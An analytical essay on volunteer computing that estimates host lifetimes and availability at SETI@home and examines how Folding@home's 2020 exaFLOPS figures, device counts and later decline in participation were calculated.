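A host's lifetime is the time from its first contact with the project to its last. In a pool of steady size, the number of active hosts equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average lifetime. A project with 100 arrivals a day and an average lifetime of 50 days will have about 5,000 active hosts. It can double that number by recruiting twice as fast or keeping hosts twice as long.

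Anderson and Fedak found that hosts at SETI@home had an average lifetime of 91 days. With 331,785 active hosts, about 3,600 new ones would have had to join each day, or 1.3 million a year, to keep the pool the same size.

Anderson and Fedak's figure understates the true average lifetime, as they acknowledge, because they measured only hosts that had been out of contact for at least a month. This excluded active hosts, and the longest-lasting hosts were the most likely to still be active. SETI@home had also moved to BOINC only recently, so no host could yet have a lifetime of several years. Resets lowered the average further, because each one created a new host record, splitting one long stay into two shorter ones.

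*Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* covers 2.7 million hosts that took part in SETI@home between January 2006 and September 2010. About 330,000 were presumably there at the start, so about 2.4 million joined over the 56 months, or roughly 1,400 a day. The pool held between 300,000 and 350,000 hosts for most of that time. Dividing 325,000 by 1,400 gives an average lifetime of about 230 days, two and a half times the 2006 estimate of 91 days. The project therefore probably needed fewer than half as many new hosts each day as that estimate implies.

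The same paper fits the lifetimes to a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts. The probability that a host is still present *t* days after joining is e^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*), with *k* = 0.58 and *λ* = 135. The paper doesn't give a unit for *λ*, but if it is days, the average lifetime is about 213 days, close to the estimate of 230.

A value of *k* below 1 means the dropout rate falls with time. On this curve, about 16% of new hosts leave in the first week, a third within a month and half within 72 days. After a year, 17% remain, and 41% of those stay for at least another year.

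The average lifetime is three times the median because a minority of hosts stay for a very long time. The 17% of hosts that last more than a year provide about two thirds of the total time hosts spend in the project, while the third that leave within a month provide less than 2%. One lasting volunteer therefore adds more to a project's long-term capacity than a large number of people who try the software and remove it.

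The curve also implies that an established pool of hosts shrinks more slowly than a group of newcomers, because long-stayers make up most of the pool. If a project of steady size stopped recruiting, about 38% of its hosts would remain a year later, compared with 17% of a group that had all joined on one day. These figures assume that people who join in a burst of publicity behave like everybody else, but they may well leave sooner.

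Hosts that joined SETI@home more recently stayed for less time than those that joined earlier. Part of this must be an artifact, since a host that joined in 2009 could not have stayed for three years by 2010. But hosts with faster processors and more memory also tended to leave sooner, and the paper could not explain why. As a result, the newest computers were underrepresented in SETI@home, and the average speed and memory of its hosts improved more slowly than those of computers in general.

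The PS3 counts allow a similar calculation. Between 24 February and 27 May 2010, about 470 new consoles joined Folding@home each day and an average of about 34,000 were active, which implies an average stay of 73 days. The figures for May to November imply 77 days. Since the project counted a console as active for 15 days after its last result, the true average was nearer two months. This is an approximation because the pool was shrinking, but consoles seem to have stayed less than a third as long as SETI@home's computers.

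### Why people stop

Nobody seems to have measured why volunteers leave, but people who ran or followed the projects have offered explanations. Kirk Pearson, who has kept a list of distributed computing projects for more than a decade, told IPS News that the projects had lost their novelty. SETI@home attracted many people with a colorful screensaver and the idea that anyone might find the first alien signal. Discoveries can take years, and Pearson thinks the average person loses interest if they don't find something quickly. Pande pointed to cryptocurrency, which offered some of the same people money to run the same kinds of hardware.

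The software can also be a nuisance. Anderson acknowledges that BOINC can make cooling fans run at high speed, which disturbs some users, and can cause glitches in a film when it wrongly treats a computer playing video as idle. It can also slow a computer at startup by launching several large tasks at once. He considers all of these problems fixable.

Electricity use is a more lasting problem. According to Coding Horror's *Folding* (2007), a PS3 and a gaming PC each used about 200 watts under load. At that rate, a machine running nonstop uses 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 1,750 a year. Some volunteers therefore cut back or stop in the summer. One contributor to *Overall F@H Stats Graph?* attributed a fall in the project's computing power to the normal seasonal drop, saying that many people on other forums were cutting back for the summer. A contributor to *Client stats seem off* had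 turned off his PS3 for the summer because of high power costs and unwanted heat. Such a machine can appear to have left the project and then returned in the fall.

### How many hours hosts give

Anderson and Fedak combine all these factors in one formula. A project's computing power is the product of nine averages:

arrival rate × lifetime × processors per host × speed per processor × on-fraction × active-fraction × CPU efficiency × resource share × redundancy factor

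The first two factors give the number of hosts, and the next two give the speed of each. BOINC measured that speed with Whetstone, a standard benchmark for floating-point arithmetic. SETI@home's 331,785 hosts averaged 1.613 gigaFLOPS, for a total of 535 teraFLOPS. The other five factors reduce this to what the project could use:

- The on-fraction is the share of the time that the BOINC client is running. On most hosts this is about the same as the time that the computer is on, because BOINC starts automatically. The average was 0.81, or more than 19 hours a day.
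- The active-fraction is the share of that running time in which BOINC may compute. It excludes periods when the owner has paused BOINC, when the hour is outside a range that the owner has set, or when the owner is using the machine and has chosen not to let BOINC run then. The average was 0.84.
- CPU efficiency is the processor time that the project's program actually gets for each second that it could run. The average was 0.899, mainly because other programs were using the processor.
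- The resource share is the part of a host's effort that goes to SETI@home when the owner also supports other projects. The average was 0.917.
- The redundancy factor allows for replication. SETI@home sent each work unit to two hosts, so the factor was about 0.5.

| After applying | Factor | TeraFLOPS left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (hardware total) | – | 535 |
| On-fraction | 0.81 | 433 |
| Active-fraction | 0.84 | 364 |
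| CPU efficiency | 0.899 | 327 |
| Resource share | 0.917 | 300 |
| Redundancy factor | 0.5 | 150 |

The five factors multiply to 0.28. Replication caused the largest single loss, 150 teraFLOPS. The other four factors together removed 235 teraFLOPS, or 44% of the hardware total. A project that needed as little replication to verify results as SETI@home later did could have obtained nearly 300 teraFLOPS from the same volunteers.

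Multiplying averages in this way assumes that the factors are independent. If people with fast computers left them on for longer, for example, the true total would be higher than the formula gives. The formula also leaves out internet access, which hosts had for 83% of the time BOINC was running. This made little difference for SETI@home because a host could download work in advance and compute offline.

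Anderson and Fedak call the 150 teraFLOPS a potential rate, and they also give two lower, sustained rates. One is the roughly 60 teraFLOPS that SETI@home had sustained "for several years", which is probably out of date for the 2006 pool, since *HEP@Home* gave the same figure in 2004. The other is 95.5 teraFLOPS for the hosts in their study, which is 36% below the potential rate and 18% of the hardware total.

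They do not explain the gap, but there are several plausible causes. The host count covers two weeks, so it includes some hosts that had already left, though at about 1,400 departures a day these would be at most 6% of the total. Server outages would have left other hosts without work. The largest cause is probably that real programs run more slowly than benchmarks. If SETI@home's program ran at about two thirds of the benchmark speed, the slower speed and the departed hosts would together account for the whole gap.

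### Generous volunteers and idle consoles

The on-fraction and active-fraction together give an availability of 68%. Later figures are similar: *The Limits of Volunteer Computing* (Anderson, 2011) gives an average of 65%, and Anderson's 2018 paper uses 60% for desktops. These averages come from people who chose to join and had not yet left. Home computers are not typically on for 19 hours a day, so the same percentages would probably be too high for the general public.

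Volunteers' settings also suggest that they were unusually willing to give computing time. In 2006, BOINC by default stopped computing while the owner was using the machine, but 72% of SETI@home's users changed this setting so that it would keep running. Only 3.3% restricted BOINC to certain hours, and those users allowed it more than 12 hours a day on average.

An average also doesn't show when a host is available. A host that is available 60% of the time might be off every night, or it might run continuously for weeks and then be off for two weeks. Anderson notes that BOINC ignores this difference when it estimates how long a task will take. In 2011, Bahman Javadi, Derrick Kondo and colleagues developed statistical models of SETI@home hosts' availability.

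PS3 owners gave far fewer hours. PlayStation Blog reported a total of 100 million hours over five and a half years, which equals only about 2,000 consoles running around the clock, but Folding@home counted between 28,000 and 38,000 active consoles in 2010. If both figures are right, a typical active console computed for roughly 5–7% of the time, or between one and two hours a day.

In late 2011, a contributor to *Client stats seem off* estimated from Folding@home's server records that PS3s were returning 100 to 150 work units an hour. At eight hours per unit, that would keep 800 to 1,200 consoles busy, while the statistics page had recently listed 21,000 as active. He was not certain that he had read the records correctly, and they covered only the server that handled most PS3 work. But both numbers can be right, because a console needed to finish only one eight-hour unit every 15 days to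 stay on the active list.

The low number of hours casts doubt on the PS3's reported computing power. All three tables from 2010 list each active console at the same 28.2 gigaFLOPS, so the project was evidently multiplying the number of consoles by a constant. That gave 800 teraFLOPS in November 2010, 29% of Folding@home's native total. If the constant was the speed of a console while it was computing, the true average was perhaps a tenth of the reported figure or less, though the constant may have allowed for some idle time. Coding Horror reports that Folding@home halved the PS3's score within days of the launch.

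The contrast with SETI@home shows that running time depends heavily on the device and its settings. Many people leave a desktop computer on all day, and BOINC starts when the computer does. A PS3 owner who had not found the option to run Folding@home automatically had to start it by hand and leave the console on after playing.

### A few people own many of the hosts

About 1% of SETI@home's users owned 14% of its hosts in 2006. Anderson and Fedak counted 1,809 people with more than ten hosts each, who had 47,397 hosts between them. Of these people, 32 had more than 100 hosts each and together owned 3% of the project's hosts.

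Few homes contain more than ten computers, so most of these fleets were probably in offices, schools and laboratories. Among hosts whose owners stated a location, 21% were at work and 5% at school. Work computers were also slightly faster than home computers, and their internet connections were nearly 40% faster.

Hosts join and leave less evenly than the averages suggest because a few owners have many of them. At 1.76 hosts per user, 1,400 new hosts a day means about 800 new people, or fewer if existing members were adding machines. The two largest owners together had 4,770 hosts, more than SETI@home gained in three average days. An administrator who installs BOINC across a company can add thousands of hosts at once, and they can disappear just as quickly if the administrator changes jobs, the company changes its security policy or the electricity bill is too high.

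## Folding@home's growth in early 2020 and the exaflop figures

Folding@home had about 30,000 active devices at the start of 2020 and several hundred thousand by the end of March. In April, its website listed its computing power as about 2.4 exaFLOPS. The project's scientific paper gives a lower figure, a peak of 1.01 exaFLOPS, mainly because its estimate uses devices counted over three days instead of 50. Both figures are in x86-equivalent exaFLOPS.

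### From 30,000 devices to exascale

In February 2020 John Chodera's laboratory, part of the Folding@home consortium, started the project's first simulations of proteins from the virus that causes COVID-19, according to Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*. The rush of volunteers came in mid-March. More than 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks, according to Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*

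The starting figure of 30,000 is imprecise. Zimmerman and colleagues use it for active devices, while Hackaday's *Behind the Scenes of Folding@Home* (2020) uses it for regular contributors. The project's website, which counted over a 50-day window, listed 110,685 CPUs just before the surge.

Folding@home updated the estimate of computing power on its website as the project grew. Volunteers discussed the new figures in forum threads such as *F@H OS Stats*, *Over 2 exaflops!* (2020) and TomJohnson's *New Stats Update 4/8/20* (2020). The full table for 25 March survives in Shilov's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020). The project announced the figure for 13 April on Twitter, according to Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020).

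| Date in 2020 | Native petaFLOPS | x86-equivalent petaFLOPS | GPUs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | 47 | 99 | About 28,000 (implied) | *F@H OS Stats* |
| 20 March | 474 | 958 | About 268,000 (implied) | *F@H OS Stats* |
| 25 March | 768 | 1,555 | 435,563 | Shilov |
| 8 April | 1,180 | 2,360 | About 650,000 (implied) | TomJohnson's thread |
| 13 April | – | About 2,400 | – | Windows Central |
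| Mid-April | – | 2,600 | – | *Over 2 exaflops!* |

The implied GPU numbers come from the gap between the native and x86-equivalent totals. CPUs count the same in both totals, so the whole gap comes from GPUs. On 25 March, it was 1.81 teraFLOPS per GPU. If the website used the same values per GPU on the other dates, the number of GPUs grew about 15-fold between early March and 25 March. The number of CPUs grew only about fivefold.

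News reports often compared a native figure with an x86-equivalent one. HotHardware's *Folding@home Flexes 470 PetaFLOPS Compute, Surpassing Top Supercomputers In COVID-19 Research Push* reported a nearly fivefold rise in March, from 98.7 to 470 petaFLOPS, but in consistent units the rise was tenfold. Windows Central made the opposite mistake by comparing 470 petaFLOPS in March with 2.4 exaFLOPS in April. The actual increase was about two and a half times, not the roughly fivefold one those figures suggest.

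Zimmerman and colleagues write that the project's computing power increased around 100-fold, but the website's totals rose only about 26-fold between early March and mid-April. The peak reported in the paper is only about ten times the early March figure. Zimmerman and colleagues may have compared that peak with a much lower starting point, but they don't give one.

### Why so many people joined

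The pandemic gave volunteers an urgent reason to take part. Zimmerman and colleagues think people liked having something to do when they felt helpless. In *Virus War Goes Viral*, an article for the chipmaker Nvidia, Merritt reports that one supporter told Greg Bowman, the project's director, that contributing had improved their mental state.

PC gamers were especially useful because many own powerful graphics cards. On 13 March Nvidia and a large online community of PC enthusiasts asked gamers to lend their GPUs to the project. "That helped a lot," Bowman said in a news article that Blockcast republished. onetheycallEric, in *Folding@home now has access to over 470 petaFLOPS of distributed compute power*, credits the appeal with bringing in about 400,000 volunteers. That figure is probably too high, since about the same number of devices joined from all sources in those two weeks.

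The same Blockcast article suggests that SETI@home's closure left tens of thousands of people looking for another project. The closure can explain only a small part of the surge, because SETI@home's roughly 145,000 hosts still had work until 31 March, and Folding@home already listed 594,000 CPUs by 25 March.

Nobody seems to have surveyed the newcomers, so the contribution of each cause is unknown. The causes also reinforced one another. The exaFLOPS announcements became news, and technology sites that reported them ran their own teams and invited readers to join.

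### What companies and institutions gave

Some companies added to Folding@home's computing power by running its client on their own machines. Others helped run its servers, which let the project handle more volunteers but did not add to its computing power.

Folding@home thanked Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, Cisco, VMware, Avast and the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips for the servers. Pure Storage, Seagate and Micron provided storage, and CERN helped manage the data. AMD, Intel and Arm worked to make the software run faster on their processors.

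Institutions also contributed computers left idle by the lockdowns. Washington University in St. Louis, where Bowman then worked, installed the client on many campus desktops while staff and students were at home. Strait (2020) reports in *Folding@home’s fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer* that La Liga, the Spanish football league, lent a supercomputer that normally looked for illegal broadcasts of its matches.

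Home computers probably supplied most of Folding@home's computing power when the project first passed one exaFLOPS. No source gives the share that came from organizations, but the 25 March table allows a rough estimate. Most data-center machines run Linux, and Linux machines supplied 11% of the project's native total that day, while Windows machines supplied 89%. The estimate is rough because some of the Linux machines were in people's homes and some of the Windows machines were in offices.

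Organizations became more important as donors in April. Contributors to the forum thread *How is our base of folders coming along?* noticed that only one of the ten accounts with the highest recent daily output had existed before that month. That account was "Anonymous", which combines everyone who never chose a username. A volunteer who had taken part for more than 15 years calculated that Nvidia's Saturn V supercomputer had done over three times his lifetime total in April. He worried about what would happen when such donors left.

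These machines make it harder to use 2020 as a guide to how much computing power the public will lend. Nvidia's decision to run the client on a supercomputer is weak evidence of how many households would run it.

### More volunteers than work

Volunteers joined faster than Folding@home could supply them with work. Bowman said its six servers, at Washington University and partner sites, easily handled three to five times the normal traffic. At 20 times the normal traffic, they could not write the returning results to disk fast enough, and the project stopped sending out work units. Bowman first mistook the strain for a software bug, according to Wondwossen's article for the US National Science Foundation, *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19*.

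By April, about 6 terabytes of results were arriving every hour, according to TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined*. Bowman's team had to stop setting up new simulations so it could move data off the servers and make room for more.

The project could not solve the shortage of work for volunteers just by buying more servers, because most of its research grants did not allow spending on equipment and specialists had to prepare each new set of simulations before volunteers could run it. A forum moderator quoted by Hackaday said that every time the project doubled its server resources, the number of people trying to help quadrupled. This can only have been a rough impression, but it matches what volunteers saw. In the thread *Wuhan Corona Virus*, a volunteer who had just heard that two servers were being set up on Microsoft's cloud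 replied that he could not get work for either his CPU or his GPU.

The servers seem to have reached their limit while the published computing power was still rising. In mid-April a contributor to *Over 2 exaflops!* wrote that the servers were still handing out no more than 130,000 work units an hour. He said this had not been enough even when the website showed 1.5 exaFLOPS, and it now showed 2.6. If he was right, much of the increase between those figures came from hardware that was waiting for work.

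At 130,000 an hour, the servers sent out about 3.1 million work units a day. The 25 March table lists just over a million CPUs and GPUs, so each could have had about three a day. That might be enough for a slow laptop, but a volunteer in the thread *Question regarding the News post on July 8* (2020) had a graphics card that finished a work unit in two hours and could have done 12 a day. A long-serving volunteer on the forum thought there was plenty of work for CPUs and that corporate donors were taking much of the work for GPUs.

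The later fall in users supports the same conclusion. The statistics site Extreme Overclocking counts named users who have completed at least one work unit in the past week. According to a later page of *Over 2 exaflops!*, this number peaked at 180,000 in late March and had fallen to 100,000 by about the end of May. Two contributors noticed no matching fall in completed work. One of them had often gone without work in late March and April, but had received it every time he asked since 12 May.

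The shortage may also have driven people away, since someone who installs the client and sees it do nothing has little reason to keep it. The project could have checked whether new hosts that waited longer for work were more likely to leave, but it does not seem to have published such an analysis.

### How the project calculated its computing power

Folding@home estimates its computing power by multiplying device counts by fixed speeds. It assumes 1.672 native teraFLOPS (3.53 x86-equivalent) for each GPU and 0.0127 teraFLOPS for each CPU core. Zimmerman and colleagues took these values from the Folding@home website's long-standing estimate. Applying them to the website's device counts for 25 March shows that the website was using nearly the same formula.

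| 25 March 2020 | Count | Native teraFLOPS | x86-equivalent teraFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 435,563 | 728,261 | 1,537,537 |
| CPU cores | 4,630,510 | 58,807 | 58,807 |
| Calculated total | – | 787,069 | 1,596,345 |
| Published total | – | 767,977 | 1,554,728 |
| Difference | – | +2.5% | +2.7% |

The small difference probably arises because the website assigned a lower teraFLOPS value to AMD's graphics cards than to Nvidia's. The table's separate rows for Windows and Linux imply about 1.43 native teraFLOPS for an AMD card. With that value, the calculated totals come within 0.1% of both published totals.

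GPUs supply more than 90% of the total in either unit, so the exaFLOPS figures depend almost entirely on how many GPUs the project counted and how fast it assumed they were. Miscounting by a million CPU cores would change the result by only 13 petaFLOPS, but miscounting by 100,000 GPUs would change it by about 350 x86-equivalent petaFLOPS.

### Three days or 50

Because the website used a 50-day window, people who joined in mid-March stayed on its list until the start of May, even if they left the same day. Its total could therefore keep growing in April even if most of the March volunteers had already left.

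The three-day window in Zimmerman and colleagues' paper excludes most of these departed devices. At the peak, the window included about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores. The formula gives 1.05 exaFLOPS for those rounded counts, and the paper reports 1.01. The lower value for AMD cards would explain most of the difference. The formula gives about 0.53 native exaFLOPS.

The paper does not give a date for the peak it reports, but its GPU count is well under half of the roughly 650,000 implied by the website's figures for 8 April. Most of the GPUs on the 50-day list had therefore not returned a result in the previous three days. Some had left the project, and others were probably still waiting for work.

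By the three-day measure, the project barely passed one exaFLOPS, and only in x86-equivalent terms. The website's native total passed one exaFLOPS by 8 April, but it included everyone who had left since February.

### One million devices or 4 million computers

*Citizen Scientists Create an Exascale Computer to Combat COVID-19* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Folding@home's scientists, says that the project grew to "over a million devices" in less than three months. Strait's article, which Washington University published on 25 June 2020, gives "over 4 million" computers to date, and Wondwossen gives 4.5 million "citizen scientists". The scientists posted their preprint three days after Strait's article, and the published version still refers to a million.

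Much of the difference seems to come from Linux machines. On 25 March the website listed 78,124 Linux CPUs. According to a contributor to *Over 2 exaflops!*, it listed 3 million, with 26 million cores, by about the end of May. Subtracting those 3 million from the university's 4 million leaves about a million computers, close to the paper's figure.

The figure of 3 million Linux CPUs almost certainly overstated the number of computers. Later in 2020 the project noticed that its GPU count was growing much faster than the number of simulations coming in. Folding@home's *Updating our CPU and GPU counts* attributes the gap to containers, which are packaged copies of a program that cloud operators can start and delete as needed. A container without permanent storage received a new identifier each time it started, so the servers counted it as a new device. The project shortened its activity window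 as a quick fix and planned to judge its performance by the amount of simulation data instead.

A contributor to *Over 2 exaflops!* said in September that some operators started a fresh copy for every work unit and then deleted it. One machine that did this every two hours would count as 36 devices in a three-day window and 600 in a 50-day window. The project described the problem only after the GPU count jumped, but the same practice would explain the 3 million Linux CPUs in May. At 0.0127 teraFLOPS per core, those CPUs alone would have added about a third of an exaFLOPS to the website's total.

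Home computers could cause the same error on a smaller scale. One volunteer with a single PC started the client by hand after each reboot, and in April the website listed 13 active clients for him in the past 50 days and three in the past seven. A site administrator later said that the statistics had been relatively accurate in April but that containers had distorted them since.

The paper's figure of a million may overstate the number of computers. On 25 March the website listed 593,983 CPUs and 435,563 GPUs, a total of 1.03 million, which is probably the source of the claim of "more than a million computers" in Merritt's article. But a gaming PC that used both its processor and its graphics card would count twice.

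The three-day peak gives a better estimate of the number of computers. If CPUs averaged 7.8 cores, as they did on 25 March, then 4.8 million cores means about 615,000 CPUs. The number of hosts was probably between 615,000, if every GPU was in one of those computers, and about 895,000, if each GPU was in a separate computer. Containers and restarts could have inflated both figures.

Folding@home had fewer volunteers than computers. Extreme Overclocking, which counted all anonymous volunteers as one person, recorded a peak of 180,000 weekly users. AWS's *Crowdsourcing a cure for COVID-19* refers to more than 200,000 volunteers. The project's list of everyone who had ever contributed grew from 1.7 million names in mid-March to 2.6 million in mid-April, but about 800,000 names had fewer than 1,000 points, many of them with only one completed work unit.

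### Was the estimate conservative?

Zimmerman and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they assumed that every device was slower than hardware released before 2015. An Intel desktop processor from 2013, for example, could reach 0.046 teraFLOPS per core, 3.6 times the value they assumed.

Simulations usually run below such speeds, though, and the devices were not all computing all the time. If the average GPU was available 60% of the time, which is typical of desktops in volunteer computing, it would have had to average 2.8 native teraFLOPS while running to match the paper's figure. Many gaming cards in use in 2020 could do that, but in late March and April the shortage of work would have kept many of them idle for much more than 40% of the time.

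In September 2020, one volunteer estimated Folding@home's total computing power from completed work. His eight graphics cards had a combined theoretical peak of about 110 teraFLOPS, and he estimated that they were doing between 1/3,000 and 1/5,000 of the project's work. That would put the total at 330 to 550 petaFLOPS, while the website showed more than 2 exaFLOPS. Even when halved to convert it to native units, the website's figure is about two to three times his. His estimate assumes that other people's hardware was as efficient as his, and containers had inflated the website's count by then.

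The paper's estimate is therefore conservative about the speed of the hardware volunteers connected, but not necessarily about how much computing they did. The simulations are firmer evidence of the project's output. Zimmerman and colleagues report simulating a total of 0.1 seconds of protein motion, whereas modern datasets often cover a few millionths of a second for a single protein.

### Comparisons with supercomputers

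Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the world's fastest supercomputer in early 2020. Zimmerman and colleagues put Folding@home's peak at five times Summit's, using Summit's theoretical maximum of 200 petaFLOPS. Windows Central reported that Folding@home was 15 times faster, because it used the 2.4 exaFLOPS given on Folding@home's website and Summit's score of about 149 petaFLOPS on LINPACK, the benchmark that determines the official ranking.

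Summit had higher scores on other tests. It reached 445 petaFLOPS on a version of the benchmark designed for AI, according to NVIDIA, and 3.3 exaFLOPS on an AI task that used less precise arithmetic, according to Merritt. By that last measure, Summit was already an exascale computer and faster than Folding@home.

LINPACK times a machine as it solves one huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers, which requires the processors to exchange data constantly. Folding@home's figure is a sum of assumed speeds for separate devices, and its GPU programs mostly use faster 32-bit arithmetic. The x86-equivalent conversion widens the gap between the two measures. In the older forum thread *Are my conversion for GPU flops relativly correct?*, a contributor who seems to have worked on the project argued that even two accurate FLOPS figures cannot be compared if the machines are running different problems.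 He suggested comparing how long each machine takes to solve the same problem.

Folding@home in 2020 may well have outperformed any supercomputer on protein simulations that divide into thousands of independent pieces, but it could not have replaced even a small one for a calculation that needs thousands of GPUs to work together. The project made a similar distinction when it announced the 2.4 exaFLOPS figure. It said its work complemented Summit, which could run short calculations on thousands of GPUs at once, while Folding@home split longer ones into small pieces and spread them around the world.

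## How far and how fast Folding@home's participation fell

By late 2025 Folding@home's website listed about 1% of the computing power it had shown in April 2020, and the number of weekly users had fallen by about 95%. That number dropped by almost half in the first nine weeks or so, then declined more slowly and eventually levelled off at around 10,000.

### The figures from 2020 to 2026

Folding@home's website shows only its current totals. In March 2025, a volunteer asked in the forum thread *Historical TFLOPS stats* where to find older ones. Another replied that the project kept none, though the Internet Archive has copies of the page from 2018 onward. Folding@home's review of 2020 gives the size of the peak but does not cover the decline. The best record of computing power in mid-2020 is therefore the thread *Over 2 exaflops!*, where contributors repeatedly posted the website's latest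 total.

Extreme Overclocking's count of weekly users is the best source for the number of people participating. A contributor to *How many points have been awarded in total?* quoted it around 1 November 2021, and a contributor to *Historical TFLOPS stats* summarized its later charts. LAR.SYSTEMS's *We Are Everything*, an undated page probably from about April 2026, gives its own count of active users without defining "active".

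| Date | Active users | Listed x86-equivalent petaFLOPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March 2020 | 180,000 | – | *Over 2 exaflops!* |
| Mid-April 2020 | – | 2,600 | *Over 2 exaflops!* |
| May 2020 | – | 2,190 | *Over 2 exaflops!* |
| About the end of May 2020 | 100,000 | – | *Over 2 exaflops!* |
| June 2020 | – | 1,990, then 1,710 | *Over 2 exaflops!* |
| About 4 July 2020 | – | Under 1,600 | *Over 2 exaflops!* |
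| Later in July 2020 | – | 1,740 | *Over 2 exaflops!* |
| August 2020 | – | 2,110 (inflated) | *Over 2 exaflops!* |
| Early September 2020 | – | Over 2,600 (inflated) | *Over 2 exaflops!* |
| November 2021 | 27,300 | – | *How many points have been awarded in total?* |
| March 2025 | 8,000–12,000 | – | *Historical TFLOPS stats* |
| 31 October 2025 | – | 24.8 | Project statistics |
| Probably April 2026 | 9,361 | – | LAR.SYSTEMS |

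The series has no figure for computing power between September 2020 and October 2025, and none after that, so it cannot show when computing power fell back to its pre-pandemic level. The number of users had probably fallen back by November 2021, when it was 27,300, slightly below the 30,000 regular contributors of January 2020. This comparison is rough because the January 2020 figure was given without the period in which someone had to be active to be counted.

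The user counts can also include the same person more than once. Extreme Overclocking counts someone who contributes to two teams as two users. One contributor to *How many points have been awarded in total?* had several usernames, and recalled cloud machines in 2020 that each seemed to have a new one. He called the number of active users "near meaningless". That seems too harsh for a fall this large, because even if half of the 180,000 users were duplicates, the drop to 9,361 would still be about 90%.

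### How long it took to lose half the users

Weekly users fell by 44% between late March and the end of May 2020. At a constant rate of loss, the number would halve in about 11 weeks, so it probably fell below 90,000 around the middle of June. The decline then slowed. From the end of May 2020 to November 2021, the number fell by 73%, halving about every nine months. It reached roughly 10,000 sometime before March 2025 and seems to have changed little since.

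A single half-life would therefore be misleading. The decline would slow in this way if the people most likely to leave went first, as they did at SETI@home. The early losses were also close to SETI@home's. The curve for SETI@home's hosts predicts that 52% of newcomers will remain after nine weeks, and Folding@home still had 56% of its peak number of users. But that 56% includes long-standing volunteers and people who joined in April and May, so the March newcomers may have left faster than the curve predicts.

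### What the 50-day window hid

Folding@home's website showed little of the early decline. In May, as weekly users fell toward 100,000, it still listed 2.19 exaFLOPS, only 16% below the peak. The site counted machines that had been active in the previous 50 days, so one that stopped in late March stayed in the total until mid-May. Computing power may also have fallen less than user numbers, since the amount of completed work stayed high too.

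The delay also affects how to read the later drops. By about 4 July the listed total was under 1.6 exaFLOPS, a full exaFLOPS below the peak. Any device that had returned a result since 15 May still counted. The hardware behind the missing exaFLOPS must therefore have sent its last result by the middle of May, although volunteers who watched the total fall in June and July looked for causes in June and July. (Some of that hardware may have been cloud containers whose operators had deleted them, and some may have come back under a new identifier.)

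After a slight recovery in July, Folding@home's listed computing power jumped in August. A contributor to *Over 2 exaflops!* noticed that the number of Nvidia GPUs had risen from 220,000 to 423,000 in two weeks. All of the increase was on Linux, and every other category was shrinking. At 3.53 x86-equivalent teraFLOPS each, 203,000 GPUs add about 0.7 exaFLOPS. The listed total passed 2.6 exaFLOPS by early September, but another contributor saw no increase in work units or points per day.

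Some of the new GPUs may have been real, since two of Nvidia's accounts were climbing the rankings at the time, but most were probably duplicate counts of cloud containers. The totals from August onward are therefore useless for measuring the decline. Before then, the lowest figure was just under 1.6 exaFLOPS, so the website never showed the project's computing power falling by half.

### The level in October 2025

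On 31 October 2025, Folding@home's website listed 12.9 native petaFLOPS, or 24.8 x86-equivalent petaFLOPS. The x86-equivalent figure is about 1% of the 2.4 exaFLOPS that the project announced in April 2020, and a quarter of the 98.7 x86-equivalent petaFLOPS that *F@H OS Stats* gives for the period before the surge.

These percentages may overstate the fall. If the website still uses the shorter activity window that the project adopted later in 2020, the 2025 total leaves out machines that the earlier totals would have included. The 2025 level is about 2.5% of the 1.01 exaFLOPS peak that the project's scientists measured over three days.

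The gap between the native and x86-equivalent totals again gives an estimate of the number of GPUs. If the website still assumes the same speeds as in 2020, the project had about 6,500 GPUs in October 2025. It had about 28,000 before the surge and listed about 650,000 in early April 2020. The rest of the 2025 total corresponds to roughly 170,000 CPU cores. Those numbers are plausible for a project with around 10,000 weekly users.

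### Faster GPUs, same assumed speed

The number of devices fell further than the computing they did, because the website assumes the same speed for every GPU, old or new. In CBT's thread *Number of active folders going down?*, from about 2014, a contributor pointed out that an old entry-level graphics card counted as much as AMD's latest model, which he thought did 50 to 100 times as much work a day.

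One volunteer complained in *folding.stanford.edu/stats/os* that the total had stayed flat or dropped even though his team's output had risen substantially. Someone replied that the software counted the operations in each work unit, but admitted that he had no information. Fixed speeds are the better explanation, because they reproduce the website's totals for 25 March 2020 almost exactly.

The project occasionally revises the assumed speeds. In the 2014 thread, a recent Nvidia card counted as about 0.34 teraFLOPS, a fifth of the average value for a GPU in 2020.

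The average output of SETI@home's hosts grew by about 21% a year, which gives a rough idea of how much outdated speeds matter. If Folding@home's GPUs improved at the same rate, each did nearly three times as much work in October 2025 as in March 2020, so 6,500 of them did about two thirds as much work as the 28,000 that the project had before the surge. The fall from the pre-pandemic level would then be about a third instead of three quarters. The fall from the 2020 peak would still be more than 90%, whichever activity window one uses.

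### Team AnandTech's record points

A Folding@home team's output can rise even as its number of active members falls. Team AnandTech, a group of volunteers from a computer hardware forum, peaked at 1,481 daily active members on 19 April 2020. In January 2026, only 40 to 50 members were active on a typical day, about 97% fewer than at the peak. Yet the team earned 37.5 billion points that month, beating its previous record of 26.9 billion from January 2024, according to *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026). On four of the last five days of the month, it ranked third in the whole project for daily output.

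Ten members earned 76% of the month's points. The member in last place earned 2,733 points, probably from a single work unit, and still counted as active.

Points are an imperfect measure of computing. StefanR5R (2026), who kept the tally on AnandTech's forum, noted that the same hardware earns different amounts on different work units, and advised members to get a passkey, a personal code that brings many more points for the same work. In the 2014 thread, the owner of a 24-core server reported earning 275,000 to 305,000 points for about 20 hours on one class of large work units, and 45,000 to 70,000 points in about the same time on ordinary units. The bonus for prompt completion also favors new hardware, so points can grow faster than computing does.

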